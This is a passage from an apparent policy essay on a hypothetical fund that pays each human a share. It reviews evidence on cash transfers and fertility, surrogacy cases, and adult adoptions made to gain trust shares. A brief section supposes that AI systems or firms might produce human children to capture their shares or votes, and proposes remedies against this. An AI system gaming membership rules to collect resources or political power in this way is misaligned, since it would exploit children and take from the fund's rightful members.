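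*Financial Incentives and Fertility* (Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov, 2013) followed over 300,000 Israeli women between 1999 and 2005, when the government was changing its child subsidy. The price of an additional child had a substantial effect on births. Income had a small effect, negative for poorer families and positive for richer ones. Older women also responded to the price, and they have less time to catch up on births they put off, so some of the change was probably in the total number of children women had, not just in when they had them.

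The response differed between communities. *The Effect of Child Allowances on Fertility* (Toledano, Frish and colleagues, 2009) found that Israel's allowances for children in larger families raised a married Arab woman's probability of giving birth by about 6% to 7%. The increase was about 3% for married ultra-Orthodox Jewish women, and the allowances had no effect on other Jewish women or Druze women.

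Quebec offered a baby bonus that paid more for third and later children. The economist Kevin Milligan attributed a 12% increase in births to it, but another economist, Kim, found little permanent effect. In *Baby Bonus, anyone?*, Malak, Rahman and Yip looked at how many children women had by the end of their childbearing years, which is the best way to tell whether an effect is permanent. They found both permanent and temporary effects. Middle-income families responded most. Third and later births also rose a lot, as expected if the size of the bonus mattered.

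Births in Spain rose by 3% after the country introduced a universal child benefit in 2007 and fell by 6% after it canceled the benefit in 2010, according to research cited in *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (Simanainen, 2025). Births also rose briefly after the government announced the cancellation but before it took effect, as fewer women had abortions. In Poland, cash transfers were associated with more births among women aged 31 to 40 but fewer among those aged 21 to 30, according to *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035*, a 2025 review.

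### Cash that doesn't depend on having a child

Randomized trials avoid the problem of finding another place to compare with Alaska. In the largest recent American trial, researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 to receive $1,000 a month for three years and paid 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on the number of children people had, in either surveys or official birth records.

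That result is only limited evidence against the Alaskan studies. The trial could rule out only increases above about 15%, so it could have missed an effect as large as Alaska's 13%. It also tested only the income effect, because participants received $1,000 a month whether or not they had another baby.

Another trial, Baby's First Years, enrolled 1,000 poor mothers who had just given birth. It paid 400 of them $333 a month and the rest $20. *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility* (Costanzo, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports that after two years, 16.4% of the mothers with the larger payment had given birth again, compared with 13.0% of the others. After three years, the figures were 25.8% and 23.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect modest effects. The smaller gap after three years would be consistent with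 some mothers having their next child sooner, rather than having more children overall. Among mothers who lived with a partner when the trial began, those who received the larger payment were about seven percentage points more likely to have another child within three years, though this estimate is also uncertain.

In Finland, a basic income seems to have reduced births among the women who received it. From 2017 to 2018 the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people and let them keep the money if they found work. Simanainen compared 462 women under 40 in this group with about 41,000 who didn't receive the payment. Between the ninth month of the experiment and its end, 5.9% of the recipients gave birth, compared with 7.8% of the others. After another 16 months, the figures had risen to 11.2% and 13.6%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

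Simanainen's explanation is that the payment made work unusually profitable for two years but did little for women at home with a baby. The government deducted it from parental benefits and stopped it entirely for anyone who received an allowance for looking after a child at home. Women therefore had a reason to work first and have children later. Women whose partners received the basic income didn't face this choice, and about 30% of them had given birth by the end of the follow-up, compared with 23% of similar women. However, only 126 women had partners who received the payment.

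Older experiments are inconclusive. Simanainen reports that in the 1970s a guaranteed income was associated with fewer births in Gary, Indiana, and more in Manitoba, but that most research on these trials found no effect. Simanainen also cites studies of lottery winners that found small increases in births.

### Payments a parent can't spend

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, has paid its members from casino profits since 1996. Adults receive the money directly, but the tribe holds each child's payments in trust until the child finishes high school or turns 21. Parents therefore get no extra cash to spend when they have a baby.

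Singh and colleagues examined monthly conceptions that led to live births from 1990 to 2006. To adjust for seasons and local conditions, they used births to white women in the same counties, who received no payments. Cherokee women aged 20 and over had about 1.7 extra conceptions one month after each payment and 1.6 three months after, or about 70 extra births over 20 payments, mostly of first children.

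Singh and colleagues report an 18% increase, but that applies only to the affected months. Across all the months from the first payment to the end of 2006, the increase is roughly 6%. Even that may be too high, because couples may have waited for a payment before trying for a baby, which would raise births after paydays and lower them at other times. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether women had more children over their lives.

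Still, the result suggests that locking away a child's money wouldn't remove every effect of a reserved share on births. The lock would stop parents from profiting in the short term, but their own shares might still make them feel secure enough to start a family. They might also be more willing to have a child who would receive an income for life.

In the fund with 100 members, parents gain almost 1,000 units a year from a child whose share they control, but lose about as much if the fund locks up the whole share. That loss could leave a large family short of food. As a compromise, the fund could pay parents the child's living costs and save the rest until the child grows up. The parents would then break even, and the child would have nearly 18,000 units at 18, plus interest. None of the studies above compares locked and unlocked payments in the same population, so we have to use judgment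 to estimate how much this would reduce births.

### A share large enough to live on

Alaska's 2024 dividend covered about an eighth of the yearly cost of a child, which Bohn and Stuart estimate at about $13,000 in money and lost work. A reserved share of 2,000 units would cover a child's living costs twice over, making it about fifteen times as large relative to the cost.

If births rose in proportion to the payment, the largest lifetime effect in Alaska would rise from 0.1 to 1.5 extra children per woman. Couples who would otherwise have had two children would have 3.5 on average, and membership would grow by 75% each generation. But the estimate for younger Alaskans is close to zero, so multiplying it by fifteen would still predict little or no increase. Children also take years of attention that money can't fully replace. The calculation mainly shows that a full income is far outside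 the range researchers have studied.

People who no longer worked might respond more strongly than Alaskans did. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend had no effect on employment, though part-time work increased. Most Alaskan parents therefore still had to fit children around a job or give up wages to care for them. If human labor earned almost nothing, parents would lose almost no income by staying home with a baby, and the reason Finnish women apparently had for waiting would disappear. A permanent share would also assure parents that their children would have enough to live on as adults, which a three-year trial could not do.

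On the other hand, people might have few children whatever the fund paid. Luo and Zhou note that births worldwide have fallen from about five per woman in 1950 to just above two, and that two-thirds of people now live in countries where births are too few to replace the population. If members would otherwise have 1.6 children per couple, the class would shrink by about a fifth each generation, and an extra 0.1 would only slow the decline. An extra 1.5 would make the class grow by about half each generation.

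The Alaskan evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to the first few decades of a small share, when most people still have jobs. Human births would then dilute each person's payment slowly enough for modest growth in the pool to offset. The evidence is a much weaker guide to what would happen once the share was most people's only income and parents could spend their children's money.

### Could the response grow over generations?

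The average response might also hide large differences between people. Suppose some couples use extra money to have another child, while others spend it on travel. If children tend to resemble their parents in this respect, each generation will include more people from the families that had more children, and the average response will rise even if nobody changes their mind about how many children they want. Bostrom and colleagues base their prediction that evolution will favor larger families on this process.

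Twin studies have found that genes account for some of the variation in family size, though the amount differs between countries and generations. Upbringing can have the same effect as genes if people who grow up with many siblings want large families themselves.

The table starts with 100 founders, who would have two children per couple without the payment. In one case, the payment raises every couple's average to 2.1. In the other, one couple in ten has three children and the rest still have two. Here, all children marry people from families of the same size and have as many children as their parents did.

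| Generation | Members if all couples respond equally | Members if one couple in ten responds | Average children per couple in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100 | 100 | 2.1 |
| Third | 116 | 124 | 2.3 |
| Fifth | 128 | 166 | 2.5 |
| Tenth | 163 | 667 | 2.9 |

The founders have 2.1 children per couple in both cases, so a researcher who measured only that average would see no difference. But by the tenth generation, the class is four times as large in the second case. After about six generations, or 180 years, each share of a fixed pool of 200,000 units would fall below the 1,000 units needed to live.

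The second case is extreme, because many people from large families have small ones, and many marry someone with different ideas about family size. Weaker inheritance would slow the process, and might stop it if social changes pushed family sizes down faster than inheritance raised them. In Alaska the response has faded since the 1980s, although four decades is too short to test a prediction about many generations.

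Social pressure can change family sizes much faster than genes can. In *Private and Social Incentives for Fertility*, Manski and Mayshar report that births among ultra-Orthodox Ashkenazi and Israeli-born Jews rose from about three per woman to six, but fell sharply among Mizrahi Jews and non-Bedouin Arabs. The paper shows that three things together could have produced this divergence: how many children people wanted for themselves, their desire to conform to their group, and the child allowances that Israel introduced in the 1970s. A payment might persuade a few couples to have another child, and their neighbors might then come to see larger families as normal.

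Once that happens, reducing the payment may not reverse it. The allowances that Toledano and colleagues studied later had only a 3% effect on births among ultra-Orthodox women, even though their families were very large. Holding children's shares in trust would also do little to discourage people who want many children for religious or personal reasons.

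## Could people be produced in order to capture shares?

If every new biological human brings a share, anyone who can arrange births and control the children's income could profit from producing people, including a company or an AI system that could never qualify for a share itself. Parents who have another child because the fund will support it usually want the child as well, but someone who wanted only the money would have no reason to stop at three or four.

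In the fund with 100 members, the spare part of one child's share would be enough to run nearly a thousand digital minds. That would tempt digital minds that earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware to produce children. If the rule instead guaranteed each human a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, each newborn would receive at least a thousand stars.

Bostrom and colleagues make a similar argument about digital minds that create surrogates to gain votes. They add in a footnote that a group of biological citizens could do much the same over a longer period, if it had many children and kept its values stable. Neither passage mentions AI systems producing biological humans, or anyone producing people for money, so the argument here extends theirs. Money is in one respect easier to capture than votes, because a voting surrogate has to agree with its maker, while a baby can't object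 to what a guardian does with its income.

Bostrom and Shulman worry that firms and states might create digital minds without the sympathy that parents normally feel for their children. A company that raised human children for their income might also lack that sympathy.

### The profit on one child

Suppose each human receives $40,000 a year, the basic income that Bostrom and colleagues imagine. Surrogacy in the United States costs foreign clients up to $200,000 per child, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025). Raising a child for 18 years adds $234,000, using Bohn and Stuart's estimate of $13,000 a year, for a total of up to $434,000. The table ignores interest.

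| Who controls the child's share until 18 | Paid to the guardian | Guardian's profit or loss | Child's savings at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardian controls all of it | $720,000 | +$286,000 | $0 |
| The fund pays the guardian $13,000 a year and saves the rest | $234,000 | −$200,000 | $486,000 |
| The fund locks up all of it | $0 | −$434,000 | $720,000 |

A guardian who controls the whole share spends $200,000 on the birth and then clears $27,000 a year, an annual return of about 11.6%. Hired carers might cost more than $13,000 a year per child, but the guardian would still make money at any cost below about $28,900. Spending less would be more profitable. A guardian who spent only $5,000 a year would make $430,000 in total, so children produced for profit might also be badly neglected.

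Dilution would eventually remove the guardian's profit, but not soon. The guardian breaks even when the share is about $24,100 a year. If a fixed pool initially paid eight billion people $40,000 a year each, the share wouldn't fall to that level until the class had gained about 5.3 billion members.

Locking up the share until adulthood turns the maker's profit into a loss, but the new adult would then have $720,000 in savings and receive $40,000 a year for life. A maker who could persuade the adult to hand over about 60% of the savings would recover all its costs, so it would need the child's loyalty to last into adulthood. Bostrom and Shulman expect that biotechnology and other methods will eventually make it possible to engineer people's motivations. A company might not need such methods if it had raised the child and was the only family the child knew.

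### What limits production today

Anyone who wanted to produce people now would have to hire surrogates. A company that wanted a million children a year would need about a million willing women, and that demand would probably raise the price of surrogacy. If upbringing costs $13,000 a year, the profit disappears once surrogacy costs $486,000. It is hard to guess what women would charge in an economy where machines do most of the work. They might be reluctant to carry a stranger's child because they have shares of their own, or they might welcome one of the few paid jobs left.

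Making eggs in a laboratory would remove the need for egg donors. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University announced that they had made 82 human eggs from skin cells. After fertilization, only about 9% developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected any clinical trial to be at least a decade of research away. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would do little to increase the number of babies, because somebody would still have to carry each one.

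Artificial wombs would make much more difference. In experiments published in 2017, fluid-filled bags kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks, but the lambs had already spent more than two-thirds of a normal pregnancy inside their mothers. The researchers designed the bags for premature babies, and carrying a pregnancy from the start is far harder.

If somebody solved it, the numbers in the table would change a lot. Suppose a machine could carry a pregnancy for $20,000 and robots could raise a child for $5,000 a year. A guardian who controlled the whole share would make a profit of $610,000. Even a guardian who received only $13,000 a year for living costs would make $124,000 by spending $5,000 of it each year and keeping the rest.

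A ban in one country might only move production abroad. In late 2026, the health news site STAT reported that clinics in countries with little regulation routinely offer "three-person IVF", an experimental fertility technique that the United States prohibits.

### People who commission dozens of children

Some very rich people already have children on a large scale. In 2023, clerks at a Los Angeles family court noticed the same name on several surrogacy petitions. Long and colleagues report that Xu Bo, a Chinese video game billionaire, was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children and had fathered, or was in the process of fathering, at least eight more. Xu told the judge by video that he hoped to have about 20 American-born sons who could take over his business. Nannies in California were raising several of his children, whom he had not yet met. The judge refused to recognize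 him as the parent of the unborn children, which left their legal status at birth uncertain.

The number of Xu's children is in dispute. His company had said on social media that he had more than 100 through surrogacy in the United States. *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that after the investigation appeared, the company accused the newspaper of fabricating information and said that only 12 were born in the United States. The court had counted at least 12.

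A California agency owner told Long and colleagues about helping to fill another client's order for 100 children, which the client had spread over several agencies. The head of a chain of fertility clinics said he had turned away a man who wanted more than 200 children at once. Because American surrogacy hearings are usually private, one agency may not know what a client has ordered from another. The chief executive of an agency that worked with Xu said he didn't know Xu was building a massive family, according to CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency to "protect surrogates"*.

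In 2025, authorities removed 21 children from a couple in the Los Angeles area after an allegation of child abuse. Some of the couple's surrogates said they had been misled about who the parents would be or how many children the couple already had, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of the L.A. Mansion Filled With Surrogate Children* (2025). White and Riddle (2025), in *Bizarre discovery of 21 children in LA home raises questions*, write that the United States has no federal regulation of surrogacy and leaves it to the states.

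None of these reports describes anyone having children to collect a public payment. Xu wanted heirs, and another executive reportedly wanted ten daughters to marry off to powerful men. Locking up a child's money would not discourage parents like these, who already pay up to $200,000 per child without expecting income from a fund. In the closest case to capturing membership, some Chinese parents used American surrogates while China had its one-child policy, because babies born in the United States were American citizens and fell outside the policy's penalties.

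### Adopting an adult to enlarge a share

Some families have tried to gain a share by adopting an adult. In one case, the founders of the company that makes Gore-Tex had set up a trust for their grandchildren. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Otto, et al v. Gore, et al* (2012) explains that the trust's formula gave less stock to grandchildren with fewer siblings, because they could expect more from their parents. Four of the founders' five children had four children each. The fifth, Susan Gore, had three sons, who would each receive 95 shares while each of their cousins received 420. If she had a fourth child, every grandchild would receive 350 shares, and her children's total would rise from 285 to 1,400.

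In 2003 Susan Gore adopted her ex-husband, Jan Otto, who was 65. He had promised to pass on whatever he received to their sons. Five days later he began to consider keeping it for himself, and by the end of 2004 he had decided to keep all the income. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Trust for Grandchildren of Wilbert L. and Genevieve W. Gore* (2011) barred him from any personal benefit because he had obtained the adoption through that promise. It also ruled that he was not a grandchild under the trust, and the Supreme Court agreed. The founders had not meant to include someone adopted as an adult for purely strategic reasons. Gore accepted in court that the adoption was "purely a device to even out Pokeberry", the family's name for the trust.

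In another case, polo club founder John Goodman adopted his 42-year-old girlfriend, which gave her a third of a $300 million trust for his two children, Courthouse News reports. He concealed the adoption from the children's mother until it was too late to appeal. In 2013, Florida appeals judges called this a fraud on the court and reversed the adoption, which raised each child's share from a third back to a half, according to the ABA Journal's *Polo mogul's adoption of girlfriend, 42, is nixed by appeals court*.

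Existing beneficiaries can't always challenge the addition of a new one in court. In the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Edwards v. Maxwell* (2017), a man tried to undo an adoption that had made his father's adopted son a beneficiary of three family trusts. The court ruled that he couldn't sue because the trustees decided whom to pay, so he had no direct and immediate right to the money. Members entitled to equal payments would have a stronger case, but one extra person would cost each of them so little that nobody would bother to sue. The fund would need an official to sue on their behalf.

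Courts can also discourage these adoptions by putting the burden of proof on the adopted adult. New Jersey presumes that someone adopted as an adult is excluded from a trust that the adoptive parent's relatives set up, according to LexBlog's *The Stranger to the Adoption Doctrine* (2024).

### Remedies that don't punish the child

Excluding Jan Otto was fair because he had agreed to the scheme, which a baby cannot do. The Los Angeles case also shows that deciding against the person who commissioned a birth can leave the child worse off. A fair remedy would keep the child in the class with a full share and take away the maker's profit.

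A ban on selling or assigning shares, like the one on selling Alaska Native stock, would stop a company from buying a child's future payments in advance, without taking anything from the child. It wouldn't stop a guardian from spending the money or a grateful 18-year-old from giving it away. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if AI systems become extremely persuasive, a person's consent might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the deal. A fund could require independent advice before a young adult gave a large sum to whoever had produced them. Applying the rule to every family would be heavy-handed, since plenty of people have good reasons to help their parents.

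A fund could let each guardian manage the money of at most, say, five children, and bar companies and AI systems from managing any. An independent trustee would manage the money of the other children. The limit should apply only to money, because limiting custody would force officials to separate siblings. A company could get around the limit by hiring guardians, much as one client spread an order over several agencies. But hired guardians might keep the money for themselves, as Jan Otto tried to do. The trustee would also have to check that guardians spent the living allowance on the child, particularly if producing children became cheap.

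Charging whoever commissioned a birth by splitting their share with the child would work badly. If a billionaire had 100 children, dividing one annual share of $40,000 among the 101 of them would give each about $396 a year. The billionaire wouldn't notice the loss, but a child with no other income would be destitute. If an AI system outside the class commissioned the births, it would have no share to split.

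A better rule would make the maker pay for each child's full share. At 5% interest, an endowment of $800,000 would produce $40,000 a year and cost more than the $720,000 a guardian could collect in 18 years. For 100 children the bill would be $80 million, about 7% of Xu's reported fortune of $1.1 billion. He could afford it, and his children would then cost the other members nothing. The charge should apply only to births beyond an ordinary family's allowance. Clinics could collect it before starting a pregnancy, and the fund would still pay the child if the maker disappeared.

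The law would have to charge the person who commissioned the birth, who may not be the genetic parent. Burleigh describes Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, whose sperm donations have led to more than 100 pregnancies, according to a clinic. He has chosen to give these children the same rights in his will as his other children. But he didn't arrange their births, and it would be unfair to charge donors like him for them.

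**Waiting periods.** If payments began at 18 with no back pay, the maker would lose $434,000, the same as if the fund locked up the whole share. But the child would reach adulthood without the $720,000 in savings. A lock is better for the child and equally effective at deterring a maker who wants the guardian's income. A waiting period would better deter a maker who is counting on the adult's loyalty, because there would be no savings to hand over, but that advantage is too small to justify denying a child 18 years of income. A waiting period would make more sense for adults who apply to join, since they can support themselves in the meantime or decide not to apply.

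**Proof that a claimant is one real person.** Inventing a baby would be much cheaper than producing one, because a guardian with a forged birth certificate could collect $720,000 without paying for a surrogate or a child. Registering a real baby under two names would be almost as profitable. A fund would need to check that each claimant exists and has enrolled only once. Babies are the hardest people to check. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, doesn't take fingerprints or iris scans from children under five. DNA tests could catch most double registrations, but a guardian could pass off the second registration as an identical twin, so officials would have to see both babies. A child whose maker had hidden the birth might have no papers, so the fund should pay the child's living costs while it investigates.

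These checks wouldn't stop anyone from producing real people, because the children would pass every test. The financial remedies also don't solve the problem of votes. In a fund with 100 voting members, a maker who raised 101 loyal children could control the vote once they grew up, even if it never touched their money. As with copies, preventing that would require unequal votes or limits on creating voters. Splitting a maker's vote among human children would give them fewer political rights than their neighbors because of how they came to exist. Limiting how many births one maker can commission would be fairer, and it could start with the surrogacy agencies and clinics that now don't know how many births their clients have commissioned elsewhere.
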